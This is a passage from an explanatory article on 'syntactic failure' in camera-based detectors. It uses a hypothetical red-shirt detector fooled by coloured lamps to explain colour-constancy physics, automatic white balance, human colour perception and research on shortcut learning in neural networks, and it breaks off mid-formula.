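# Syntactic failure in learned perception: when a "red shirt" detector responds to red light, red cloth or a colour shift

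## Where does the red-shirt example come from, and what is a syntactic failure?

Many robots, phones and cars use detectors, which are programs that find things in camera images, such as faces, pedestrians, apples or people in particular clothes. A detector takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a label or a location. The numbers record light, so the detector can be wrong about the objects its users care about. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, call this error a *syntactic failure*, meaning that a robot system fails to correctly identify objects in the world or their properties. Smart and Grimm are roboticists at Oregon State University, and Hartzog is a law professor. Their article, in the Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies, is mainly about legal fault for harm that nobody foresaw.

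Smart and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to identify all people in red shirts. It might instead pick out people in white shirts under a red light, or people-shaped objects draped in red cloth, and it might miss a person in a red shirt under a blue light. Coloured light explains the errors with the white and red shirts, because it changes what reaches the camera but not the shirt. The draped object really is red, so the mistake there is taking it for a person. They offer the example as an illustration and report no experiment on it.

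The article distinguishes three other failures. A *semantic failure* is a failure to translate what people want into software. A security robot told to question anyone it sees after hours might leave the building to question a passer-by on the street. A *testing failure* is a gap in the tests, as when nobody has tried the detector on a red shirt under a red light. A *warning failure* occurs when users do not learn of a problem they could have avoided. One accident can involve several of these.

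The names come from grammar. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2018), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, proposed that the buyer of a robot describe its job in a restricted vocabulary of nouns for objects, verbs for actions and modifiers for attributes. That vocabulary is the syntax. The semantics are the relationships the buyer builds from it, such as "confront a person after detecting one". In these terms "person" and "shirt" are nouns and "red" is a modifier, so a robot that gets one of them wrong has failed at the level of single words, before deciding what to do next. The test for a word can be very simple. In the paper's example of a factory patrol robot, "person" means only a person-shaped blob in an infrared camera image.

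### What a face detector detects

The definition rests on a claim about all such software, which Smart and colleagues illustrate with the face detectors in phones and digital cameras. They say this software detects groups of pixel values that are correlated with the presence of a face, rather than faces themselves. Most of the time a face did produce those values, and the software works as people expect, but sometimes a poster or a sketch on a whiteboard produced them. They write that a robot patrolling an art museum at night with orders to photograph anyone it encounters may spend much of its time on portraits of "long-dead Dutch merchants and their wives".

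Detectors vary in how easily they mistake a likeness for the real thing. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected five thousand web images of objects in which people see a face, such as a coffee stain with two eyes and a smile. They ran RetinaFace, a strong detector trained on photographs of human faces, and it rarely detected a face in them. Two versions of it had an average precision, a score that rises with faces found and falls with false alarms, of 7.9% and 2.8%. Further training on animal faces, with no face-like objects among the training images, raised the scores to 16.7% and 15.4%. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used the same collection and found that RetinaFace detected a face in about 1% of the face-like regions.

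So a good detector does not respond to just any two dots and a line. This does not show that it would avoid the museum error, since a portrait reproduces a human face in detail, whereas a coffee stain only hints at one, and neither study tested portraits. The animal result does support the general claim that the training images determine which pattern the software detects as a "face", and that training it on different images changes that pattern.

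Chen and colleagues also asked models that answer in words what kind of face an image showed. Qwen2-VL, a small model that takes images and text, answered "human" for half of the face-like regions. It also answered "human" for all 400 patches of plain colour, so that answer was no evidence that it had detected a face. When the researchers removed the explanations of the categories from the question and left only their names, the model no longer answered "human" for any of the plain patches.

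Grimm describes the same problem in a robot with an arm and a gripper in the Brookings commentary *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems*. A manager asks for a robot that can see an apple and pick it up. The developers build a camera system that detects red pixels in a rough circle, estimates the circle's position from two consecutive images, moves the gripper there and closes it. When the camera detects a hot-air balloon printed on somebody's shirt, the robot tries to drive its gripper through the person. Grimm remarks that this failure is no surprise to anyone who has read the description of the implementation, and shocks only those who had heard that the robot could "see apples".

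### A bad threshold and a badly learned rule

The same error can arise in two quite different ways. In one, a person writes the rule. A digital camera gives three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue light, and a programmer decides which combinations count as red. Smart and colleagues point out how much such a set differs from the human idea of red. People treat pink as a sort of red, but the program treats a shade just outside the boundary as not red, exactly as it treats blue. If the programmer draws the boundary badly, the program misses red objects or counts other objects as red. The mistake is then in the code, where another programmer can read it and change it.

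In the other history, the developer shows a learning program many examples and lets it work out a rule that fits them. A modern network does this with millions of adjustable numbers, none of them labelled "red". Smart and colleagues suppose that the red-shirt detector at first labels red apples as people. The developer then adds pictures of red apples tagged "not human" until the errors stop. How well this works depends on the number of examples and how much they vary in lighting, background, size and type of apple. The result holds only for inputs like the training images, "for a very complicated definition of 'like'".

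Research on shortcut learning deals with the learned rule, and to follow it one needs to know how the learning goes.

### How training on labelled images can go wrong

In supervised training, developers start with a collection of images, each labelled "person in a red shirt" or "no such person". The network calculates a score from the pixels of an image, using adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start, the parameters are more or less arbitrary, and so are the scores. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. The training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The labels record only whether each image contains a person in a red shirt, not what in the image makes the label correct.

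Before training, developers usually set aside a random part of the collection as a test set. A high score on these unseen images shows that the network has done more than memorise. But because the split was random, the test images share any systematic patterns in the training images, including those nobody thought about.

A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can use, such as a patch of red or the outline of a shoulder. The *intended concept* is what the designers want the model to detect, in this case a person wearing a red shirt. A *proxy* is a different feature that accompanies the intended concept in the training data, such as red pixels in the middle of an upright figure. Training data are *narrow* when the proxy and the intended concept always appear together. For example, if every training photograph shows people in ordinary daylight, red shirts always produce red pixels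 and white shirts never do, so no training image can show whether the network has learned to detect the shirt or the pixels. Finding out requires a *conflict case*, an image where only one of the two is present, such as a white shirt under a red light.

A *confound* is a factor that varies together with the intended concept in the data, so that a model can use it instead. If the photographs of red shirts all come from a football ground and the others from offices, then grass, floodlights and the make of camera all predict the label. Statisticians keep the word "confounder" for a common cause of two things, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that machine-learning papers often use it more loosely, for the misleading feature itself. The survey also separates confounds that exist in the world from those created by how the data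 was collected. An example of the first kind is that waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. An example of the second is a photographer's signature that occurs only on the waterbird pictures.

People cannot always see a confound. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. In a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers also recompressed ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with 22 different settings. They gave each class of object its own setting and varied how often a picture received the setting of its class. Weak links between class and setting did no noticeable harm. Strong links lowered accuracy on the ordinary test photographs but raised it on test photographs that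 had the same link built in. A developer who had only the second test set would have concluded that the model was improving.

People usually discover the failure after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, the red-shirt detector is trained on daylight photographs and then used in a room with coloured lamps.

*Shortcut learning* connects these notions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images with the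 same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to guessing when the shapes are in other places, because it learned location and ignored shape. The moons were also smaller, so a network could get full marks on the ordinary test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels.

Their real-world examples follow the same pattern. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at the beach. A classifier that found pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

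Researchers have since defined shortcuts in several ways, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified formal definition. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails after a distribution shift. Others use the term if the feature's link with the label is not causal, and a third group uses it if small adversarial changes to the input can break the feature.

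*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines failure after a shift by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. This definition fits noisy data well. But if the core part is the true colour of the shirt on a real person, it already settles the label, and red pixels can add nothing to it even in training. Under this definition they would not count as spurious, however heavily the detector relied on them. The definition applies when the core part leaves some uncertainty about the label, as the imperfect evidence about the cloth in an image does.

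Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by testing a model on pairs of conflicting inputs. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 if it does not, minus 1 if the correct answers are the same and 0 if they differ. For example, a detector that uses only pixel colour gives different answers for a white shirt under a white lamp and the same shirt under a red lamp. The correct answers are the same, so the pair scores 0 − 1 = −1. The detector gives the same answer for a red shirt under white light and a white shirt under red light if their pixels match. The correct answers differ, so this pair scores 1 − 0 = 1. The *shortcut bias* is half the difference between the average scores for these two kinds of pair. Here it is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the largest possible value. A detector that always responded to the colour of the cloth would score 0 on every pair and have no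 bias.

### Is the failure in the sensing or in the order?

All these measures depend on someone supplying a correct answer, which makes it somewhat harder to separate syntactic failure from semantic failure.

Smart and colleagues interpret the red-shirt errors as syntactic. In their view, colour is a property of the shirt that the robot has no sensor for, so the software estimates it, badly, from the light that reaches the camera. They even treat the choice of which pixel values count as "red" as syntactic.

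Yet turning the word "red" into a set of numbers looks a lot like translating what people want into software, which is their definition of a semantic failure. If nobody said what "red shirt" should mean under a red lamp, the specification is partly at fault. Their earlier paper gives this reading some support. Grimm and colleagues ask the buyer to list assumptions along with the nouns and verbs, and the list for their patrol robot includes lighting, with two values, "dim" and "lights on". If a buyer had added coloured lamps, the developer would have had to build something different. In Grimm's account of the apple robot, "see an apple" similarly became "identify red pixels" somewhere between the manager and the code.

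In the machine-learning literature, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also observes that a model's task is generally not precisely defined, and that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Water in the background misleads a model that should classify birds by their bodies, but it is the right feature for one that should classify them by habitat. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A lighting technician who wants to know which performers look red on camera would count the white shirt under the red lamp as a correct detection.

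The syntactic reading is still the better one for the cases in the original example. Anyone who sends a robot to find people in red shirts would reject a draped dummy at once, and would settle a doubt about the lamp by looking at the shirt in daylight. The order had a clear enough meaning, and the system failed to meet it. A fuller specification would have told the developer where to expect trouble, but it would not have given the camera a way to measure cloth. The semantic reading is better when the ordinary meaning doesn't settle the case, as with a pink shirt or a white one with red stripes, because the detector can't be wrong until someone decides whether those count as red shirts.

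With a learned detector, it is harder to separate a gap in the specification from a gap in training, because the labelled images serve as both the specification and the training data. If they include no shirt under a coloured lamp, the specification doesn't cover that case and the network hasn't been trained on it. A developer who adds such photographs must first decide how to label them.

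## Why can a camera not tell a red shirt from a white shirt in red light?

A camera records the light that reaches it from a shirt, and that light depends on both the cloth and the lamp. *Reflectance* is the share of light of each colour that a surface sends back, and it is a property of the cloth. The *illuminant* is the light falling on the scene, with its own colour and strength. Each of a pixel's three values, one per colour channel (red, green and blue), is roughly a product:

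pixel value = reflectance × illuminant

Suppose a white shirt reflects 0.9 of the light in every channel, so that its reflectance is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), and a red shirt has the reflectance (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). A white lamp supplies (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), a red lamp (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a blue lamp (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Multiplying channel by channel gives these pixel values:

| Shirt | Lamp | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
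| White | White | (0.81, 0.81, 0.81) |
| Red | White | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) |
| White | Red | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) |
| White | Blue | (0.09, 0.09, 0.81) |
| Red | Blue | (0.09, 0.01, 0.09) |

A red shirt under white light and a white shirt under red light produce the same pixel values. A detector that reads only those pixels receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A larger network or more training photographs cannot change that. Smart and colleagues make the same point with a red ball under white light and a white ball under red light. The blue lamp causes the opposite error. It gives the red shirt equal red and blue values, which make a dark purple, so a rule that requires a high red value misses the shirt.

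A pink shirt (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) under an equally pink lamp also produces the same pixel, (0.81, 0.09, 0.09). According to *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), infinitely many pairs of a corrected image and a colour cast can explain one photograph. In *Convolutional Color Constancy*, Barron (2015) illustrates the problem with a single yellow pixel, which could come from a white object under yellow light or a yellow object under white light.

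### What three numbers leave out

The product rule simplifies what happens in the sensor. Light is a mixture of many wavelengths, and each channel adds up a whole range of them. For a matt surface, the fuller formula in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) comes down to this:

f_c = m ∫ I(λ) S(λ) ρ_c(λ) dλ

f_c is the value in channel c, and λ is the wavelength. I(λ) is the illuminant's strength at that wavelength, S(λ) is the reflectance, and ρ_c(λ) is the sensor's sensitivity in that channel. The factor m depends on the angles between surface, lamp and camera. The product rule replaces the integral with one reflectance value and one illuminant value per channel.

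Each channel records only a total, and different mixtures of wavelengths can have the same total. *Color Constancy by Learning to Predict Chromaticity from Luminance* (2015) points out that, for this reason, even full knowledge of the illuminant is not generally enough to recover a surface's true colour. Two cloths that match under one lamp can differ under another, and vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. Measuring the lamp exactly would let a camera tell a white shirt from a red one, but it would not distinguish every pair of similar reds.

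The three numbers are also noisy. Light arrives as separate photons, and *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting random variation as unavoidable. Phone cameras often have to multiply a weak signal, which amplifies the noise too. The finished picture usually has 8 to 10 bits per channel, and 8 bits allow only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. On a linear 8-bit scale, the red shirt under the blue lamp becomes (23, 3, 23). To recover the reflectance, a program has to divide by the illuminant, which is only 0.1 in the red and green channels. An error of one level in either of those channels shifts the estimated reflectance by about 0.04, nine times as much as in the blue channel.

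With a blue lamp ten times dimmer, the red shirt gives a red value of 2, and a black shirt that reflects 5% of the light gives 0. Noise of two levels can then hide the difference between red and black. Cameras reduce the rounding problem by encoding brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more levels, but the noise remains.

If the lamp emits no red light, the camera has no red signal to amplify. Under a pure blue lamp (0, 0, 0.9), the red shirt and a dark grey shirt (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both give (0, 0, 0.09). Dividing by the illuminant fails because the red channel is zero divided by zero. Only a different lamp or another kind of sensor could supply the missing measurement.

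### How the rest of the picture helps

Most photographs also show what is behind the shirt. If a white shirt is in front of a white wall, the pixels of both are (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) under the red lamp. A red shirt under the white lamp has the same pixel values, but the wall behind it is (0.81, 0.81, 0.81). A program that had reason to treat the wall as white could infer the lamp's colour from the wall's pixels.

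Shiny spots are another clue to the lamp's colour. The full formula in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* has a second term for light that bounces straight off the surface, and this term does not contain the reflectance. A highlight on a glossy button therefore has roughly the colour of the lamp, whatever the button's colour.

A program that has estimated the illuminant can apply the *von Kries correction*, which divides each channel by the estimate for that channel. For the white shirt under the red lamp, this gives (0.81/0.9, 0.09/0.1, 0.09/0.1) = (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which is white. For the red shirt under the white lamp, it gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is red. Both shirts produced the same pixels, so getting the right colour depends entirely on the estimate of the lamp.

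The simplest estimate assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, which is called the *grey-world* assumption. In a picture divided equally between a white shirt, a red chair (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), a green plant (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and a blue door (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the average reflectance is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a medium grey. Under the red lamp, the average of all pixels is (0.45, 0.05, 0.05). The program divides this by the assumed grey of 0.5 and correctly estimates the lamp's colour as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). It then divides every pixel by that estimate, and the shirt comes out white and the chair red.

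The choice of 0.5 affects only the overall brightness. A bright lamp on dark surfaces can give the same picture as a dim lamp on light ones, so these methods estimate only the ratios between the colour channels.

The method fails when red cloth fills the frame. Under the white lamp, every pixel is then (0.81, 0.09, 0.09), and so is the average. The program estimates a strong red lamp, (1.62, 0.18, 0.18), and dividing by that estimate turns the cloth medium grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If a white shirt fills a quarter of the picture and a red curtain fills the rest, the corrected shirt has three times as much green and blue as red, so it looks blue-green. *Adaptive Gray World-Based Color Normalization of Thin Blood Film Images* (2016) attributes the method's poor results on ordinary images to the fact that real scenes need not average to grey.

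The *white-patch* method takes the highest value in each channel as the colour of the lamp. It gets the curtain and the white shirt right, because the shirt supplies the highest values. Like grey-world, it fails when red cloth is all the camera sees, and the cloth comes out white. *Probabilistic Color Constancy* (2020) gives a single formula for both methods. The estimate for each channel is proportional to (average of vᵖ)^(1/p), where v stands for the pixel values in that channel. With p = 1 this is the plain average used by grey-world, and as p grows it approaches the maximum used by white-patch.

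Newer methods learn from photographs which illuminants are likely. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (Afifi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 3,224 phone pictures, some taken under coloured LED light, with the true illuminant of each scene measured using a colour chart. It defined error as the angle between the estimated and true illuminants, drawn as arrows in a space with red, green and blue axes. On this measure, mistaking the red lamp in the example for a white one would be an error of about 46 degrees.

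On 400 test pictures, grey-world had an average error of 6.23 degrees. The best learned method, which used the time of day, camera settings and noise as well as the colours, averaged 1.84 degrees, but its largest error was 35.4 degrees, compared with 28.1 for grey-world. A low average therefore does not rule out a large error in a strangely lit room. *A Multi-Hypothesis Approach to Color Constancy* (2020) includes an example in which a learned method wrongly treated a stone building as white, although the picture made that answer plausible.

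### What automatic white balance changes

Most cameras make this kind of correction, called *automatic white balance*, before a detector receives the image. Delbracio and colleagues describe how the camera estimates the illuminant from the sensor's values and divides each colour channel by the illuminant's value in that channel. The camera then converts the result to a standard colour space, adjusts colour and contrast, and compresses the file. The user can instead choose a fixed setting for sunlight or fluorescent light, which the manufacturer measured in the factory.

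Dividing by the estimated colour of the light helps the red-shirt detector when the estimate is right. But the camera usually applies one estimate to the whole picture. If daylight falls on one half of a room and a red lamp lights the other, no single estimate suits both halves. If the camera divides by the colour of the daylight, a white shirt near the lamp still looks red.

*Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* (2025) notes that commercial systems often aim for a pleasing white balance instead of an accurate one. Afifi and colleagues had a photographer adjust each picture to look natural and attractive, then showed 20 people this version beside the neutral one. The viewers chose the photographer's version as more natural in about 72% of trials.

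According to Delbracio and colleagues, a manufacturer may sell the same camera with different settings for the later colour adjustments in different regions, and cameras sold in Asia and South America often give slightly more vivid pictures. A threshold for "red" that works on one camera may therefore fail on another.

White balance can also change a shirt's pixels from one frame to the next even when the shirt and the lamp stay the same. Suppose a robot whose camera uses simple grey-world white balance approaches a person in a red shirt, against medium-grey surroundings under white light. When the shirt fills a tenth of the picture, its corrected red value is 7.7 times its green value. When it fills four-fifths, its red value is only twice its green value. A detector that required at least three times as much red as green would detect the shirt from across the room but miss it close up.

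Actual cameras use better estimates than this, but the colours still drift. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2017) found in *Photometric Stabilization for Fast-forward Videos* that videos from consumer cameras often vary in colour and tone because of automatic white balance and exposure. Cameras can smooth the estimate over time, but *Fast Fourier Color Constancy* (2016) explains that too little smoothing makes the picture change erratically, while too much makes the camera slow to respond when a coloured light comes on. The same paper suggests using earlier frames when the current one is ambiguous, as when it could show either a blue wall under white light or a white wall under blue light. A robot that had watched someone walk from daylight into red light would likewise have evidence about the shirt from earlier frames that is missing from the current one.

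### How people judge colour under coloured light

The human eye has the same problem, because the light it receives depends on both the surface and the lamp. *Colour constancy* is the ability to judge a surface's colour correctly when the lighting changes. Researchers often measure it on a scale where 0% means the apparent colour changes as much as the light reaching the eye, and 100% means it does not change at all. *Colour Calibration of a Head Mounted Display for Colour Vision Research* reports about 30% with flat coloured patches and about 90% in realistic scenes, which suggests that people rely heavily on a surface's surroundings to judge its colour.

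Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, tested people in ordinary rooms. Sixteen participants brought objects whose colour they knew well, such as an orange sweater. The experimenters took the objects away, covered the windows with coloured filters and gave the participants at least two minutes to adapt. Each participant then picked the chip that matched the object's colour from a set of 1,600. The chip they had chosen in plain daylight counted as correct. Under the filters, people picked the right hue, out of 40, in 35% of cases, and the right hue or one next to it in 95%. The researchers concluded that constancy was as good as people's memory for colour allowed.

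These rooms were full of familiar things and lit by tinted daylight. A strong red lamp is a harder case. Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite older observations that constancy is poorer under highly saturated light. Pearce, Crichton and colleagues (2014) compared daylight colours with unusual ones in *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised for Blue Daylight Illuminations*, and the title states their conclusion. People can also disagree about the same image. In 2015, some people saw the dress in a photograph as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. So a person might well misjudge a white shirt under a red lamp in an otherwise empty room.

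People can apparently identify the colours of objects without an accurate estimate of the light. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) reviews experiments in which people did this even though they judged the colour of the light poorly and inconsistently. They may do it by comparing surfaces with each other. By the product rule, the illuminant cancels out of the ratio between the pixel values of two surfaces under the same lamp. A red shirt against a white wall has the ratios (1, 0.11, 0.11) under all three lamps in the example, and a white shirt has (1, 1, 1). But ratios alone do not reveal the colour of the wall, and a red shirt against a red wall also has (1, 1, 1). *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy in simultaneous identification* notes that, after decades of research, scientists still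 do not fully understand how the visual system achieves constancy.

### A network compared with people

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues tested whether a neural network could reproduce the human pattern, including the mistakes. Their network predicts the reflectance at every pixel directly, without first estimating the lamp's light and dividing by it. They first trained it on computer-generated images, for which the software supplies the true reflectances. They then trained its second half further on two virtual scenes, an office and an outdoor landscape, under the five lights of the experiment.

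Twenty people, ten per scene, viewed the same places in virtual reality and memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. After a minute under neutral, blue, yellow, red or green light, they had to pick the matching lizard from five. Choosing the one with the same reflectance as the original counted as 100% constancy. Choosing the one that sent the eye the same light as the original had under the neutral lamp, as someone matching pixels would, counted as 0%. Two lizards lay between these, and one lay beyond the perfect match. The researchers worked out the network's choice from the colours it predicted for the same lizards.

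They then made one clue at a time useless and measured how many points the constancy score changed:

| Change to the scene | People, indoors / outdoors | Network, indoors / outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| The surface under the lizard looks the same under every light | −24 / −14 | −17 / −16 |
| A bright object looks white under every light | −8 / −1 | 0 / −11 |
| Added objects shift the scene's average colour against the light | −23 / −14 | −37 / −64 |
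| Altered surfaces shift the average colour against the light | −76 / −73 | −87 / −78 |

Changing the surfaces throughout the scene removed most of the colour constancy in both people and the network. People and the network differed most clearly when objects were added to the outdoor scene. The researchers explain that the network's predictions for the different lizards were so close together there that its score became unreliable.

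They also calculated an overall agreement score, on which 1 means that a method agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The network scored 0.76, the next-best methods (both refinements of the simple averages described above) about 0.57, and white-patch 0.02. Plain grey-world seemed to do well outdoors only because grass and trees made the average colour green. Its constancy score there was about 117% to 123% under green and yellow light, and below 15% under blue and red.

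The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it was trained on these two scenes under these five lights, whereas grey-world and the other simple methods use no training. Its near-perfect scores in the unaltered scenes are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in a new room. The test object was also grey, so the experiment did not measure how well the network would recognise red cloth.

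A second experiment, with leaves of four different colours under the lizards, gives some idea of how well the network works under red light. Indoors, its score under the red lamp stayed between about 103% and 114%, even when the researchers kept the light from the leaf constant. Outdoors, with that light also kept constant, the score fell to between 51% and 77%. The researchers suggest that shadows, indirect light and more varied surfaces make the outdoor scene harder.

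## Why does training settle on colour instead of the shirt?

A detector can use the wall behind a shirt to allow for the lamp, but only if training has produced a rule that does so. Suppose a developer trains the red-shirt detector on photographs of people in red shirts and people in other shirts, all under white light, with nothing else red in any picture. At least four rules then label every training photograph correctly:

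- *Any red*: answer yes if the picture contains red pixels.
- *Red region*: answer yes if it contains a red area about the size of a torso.
- *Red figure*: answer yes if a red area lies within a person-shaped outline.
- *Red garment*: estimate the lamp's colour, allow for it, and answer yes if a figure is wearing a red garment.

A pixel counts as red here if its red value is high and at least three times its green and blue values. The rules give different answers on the conflict cases:

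| Rule | Apple close to the camera | White shirt, red lamp | Dummy draped in red cloth | Red shirt, blue lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any red | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red region | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red figure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red garment | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Correct answer* | No | No | No | Yes |

"Any red" and "red region" are wrong on all four pictures, so these pictures can't be used to distinguish them. A picture of an apple on the far side of the room could be, because the apple has red pixels but is too small to count as a red region. "Red garment" is right on all four, provided the scene has enough clues about the lamp. It is still not quite the intended concept, because it would accept a shop mannequin in a red shirt.

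All four rules fit the labels equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its structure, its starting parameters and how training adjusts them.

### A test with four equally good cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) deliberately set up this kind of tie. They added colour to dSprites, a collection of small computer-generated pictures of simple shapes on a black background. The resulting collection has nearly three million pictures, covering every combination of shape, scale, orientation, position and colour.

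For the main test, the researchers used three values each of colour, shape, scale and orientation, and made the four cues change together. For example, every picture in class 1 might show a small red square at one angle, and every picture in class 2 a medium-sized green ellipse at another. Only the position varied freely. The training set therefore contained only three of the 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. The researchers call this a *diagonal* dataset, because in a grid of colours against shapes the training pictures would all lie on the diagonal. A network can label the training pictures perfectly by using any one of the four cues.

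The *off-diagonal* pictures reveal which cue a network has learned. Suppose it receives a shape with the scale of class 1, the colour of class 2 and the outline of class 3. If it answers 1, it went by scale, if 2, by colour, and if 3, by shape. To measure this over all combinations, the researchers calculate an *unbiased accuracy* for each cue k:

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

K is the number of cues (4), and L is the number of values per cue (3). f(X) is the class the network predicts for a picture X, and i_k is the class that cue k indicates in that picture. The sum runs over all 81 combinations. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour. It scores 33.3% for shape, the level of guessing, because colour and shape indicate the same class in 27 of the 81 combinations. No network can score 100% for two cues, since any two cues indicate different classes in some pictures.

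The researchers trained three kinds of network, ten times each, from different random starting parameters. The first was a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers. The second was ResNet20, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

All three models relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with an unbiased accuracy near 100% for colour. In the feed-forward network and the transformer, accuracy for the other three cues stayed at the 33.3% chance level. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Repeated runs differed little. Without colour among the cues, scale became the dominant one.

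So the networks consistently favoured colour, even though the cues predicted the labels equally well in the training data. They could still learn to classify by shape, and did so when the researchers trained them on all the combinations with shape as the label.

The pictures are much simpler than photographs of people, though. Each shows one flat, evenly coloured shape with no shadows, and lighting never changes its colour. The experiment shows that training can settle on colour even when other cues would work equally well, but it doesn't show how often this happens with photographs of shirts.

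### Why simple rules are easier to find

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the length of the rules. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a cue, they take the complexity of the simplest model that can reproduce its labels. Nobody can compute this exactly, so they counted parameters instead. They trained ResNet20 in different widths on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest version with a training error below 1%:

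| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

Even the largest network they tried did not fully learn orientation. The order is the same as the order of preference in ResNet20.

To connect complexity with preference, the researchers draw on earlier theoretical work about what a network computes if someone sets its parameters at random. The probability p(f) of getting a particular function f has an approximate upper limit:

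p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants. If a were 1, a rule that took ten more bits to describe would have a limit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower. Simple rules therefore tend to occupy far more of the space of possible parameter settings than complicated rules, so training is more likely to settle on a simple one.

Scimeca and colleagues checked this by taking a ResNet20 that classified by one cue, changing its parameters by a random amount and training it again. Networks that had used colour went back to it even after large changes. Networks that had used shape, scale or orientation switched to colour more often as the changes grew. The researchers also traced a path through the parameter space from a colour solution to an orientation solution, keeping the loss on the diagonal data near zero. The network continued to classify by colour until it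 was close to the orientation end.

These results fit the theory, but they come from four cues in one artificial dataset. The match is also not exact, because ResNet20 preferred scale to shape even though the region around the shape solutions was larger than the region around the scale solutions.

For the red-shirt detector, the theory favours the rules at the top of the table. "Any red" needs one comparison of colour values, repeated at each pixel. "Red region" also has to measure an area, and "red figure" has to recognise people in many poses. "Red garment" needs all that and an estimate of the lamp's light. No experiment has measured the complexity of these four rules, and their order could change if the network had already learned from other data to find people.

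The preference for simple cues also occurs without colour. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used black-and-white pictures of 30 by 30 pixels, divided into three classes, with two cues to the class. One cue was whether dots were spread evenly or gathered in the middle or the corners. The other was a set of three symbols, such as two plus signs and a cross, placed at random. After training on pictures with both cues, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units classified the dots alone with 96.17% accuracy and the symbols alone with 33.26%, about chance for three classes. The same kind of network reached 100% when trained on the symbols alone, but this took an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots.

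### How easily the network can pick up a feature

Simplicity explains which feature a network learns when two predict the label equally well, but some networks use a proxy that predicts the label less well than the intended feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

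They generated data with a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut did so no more often. Each feature was a single number, which they multiplied by an amplification factor and spread over 100 input values. A larger factor made the feature more available without making it more informative.

They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had little.

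For a wide network with one hidden layer, and under several simplifying assumptions, the researchers also derived a formula for the trade-off. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut if

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

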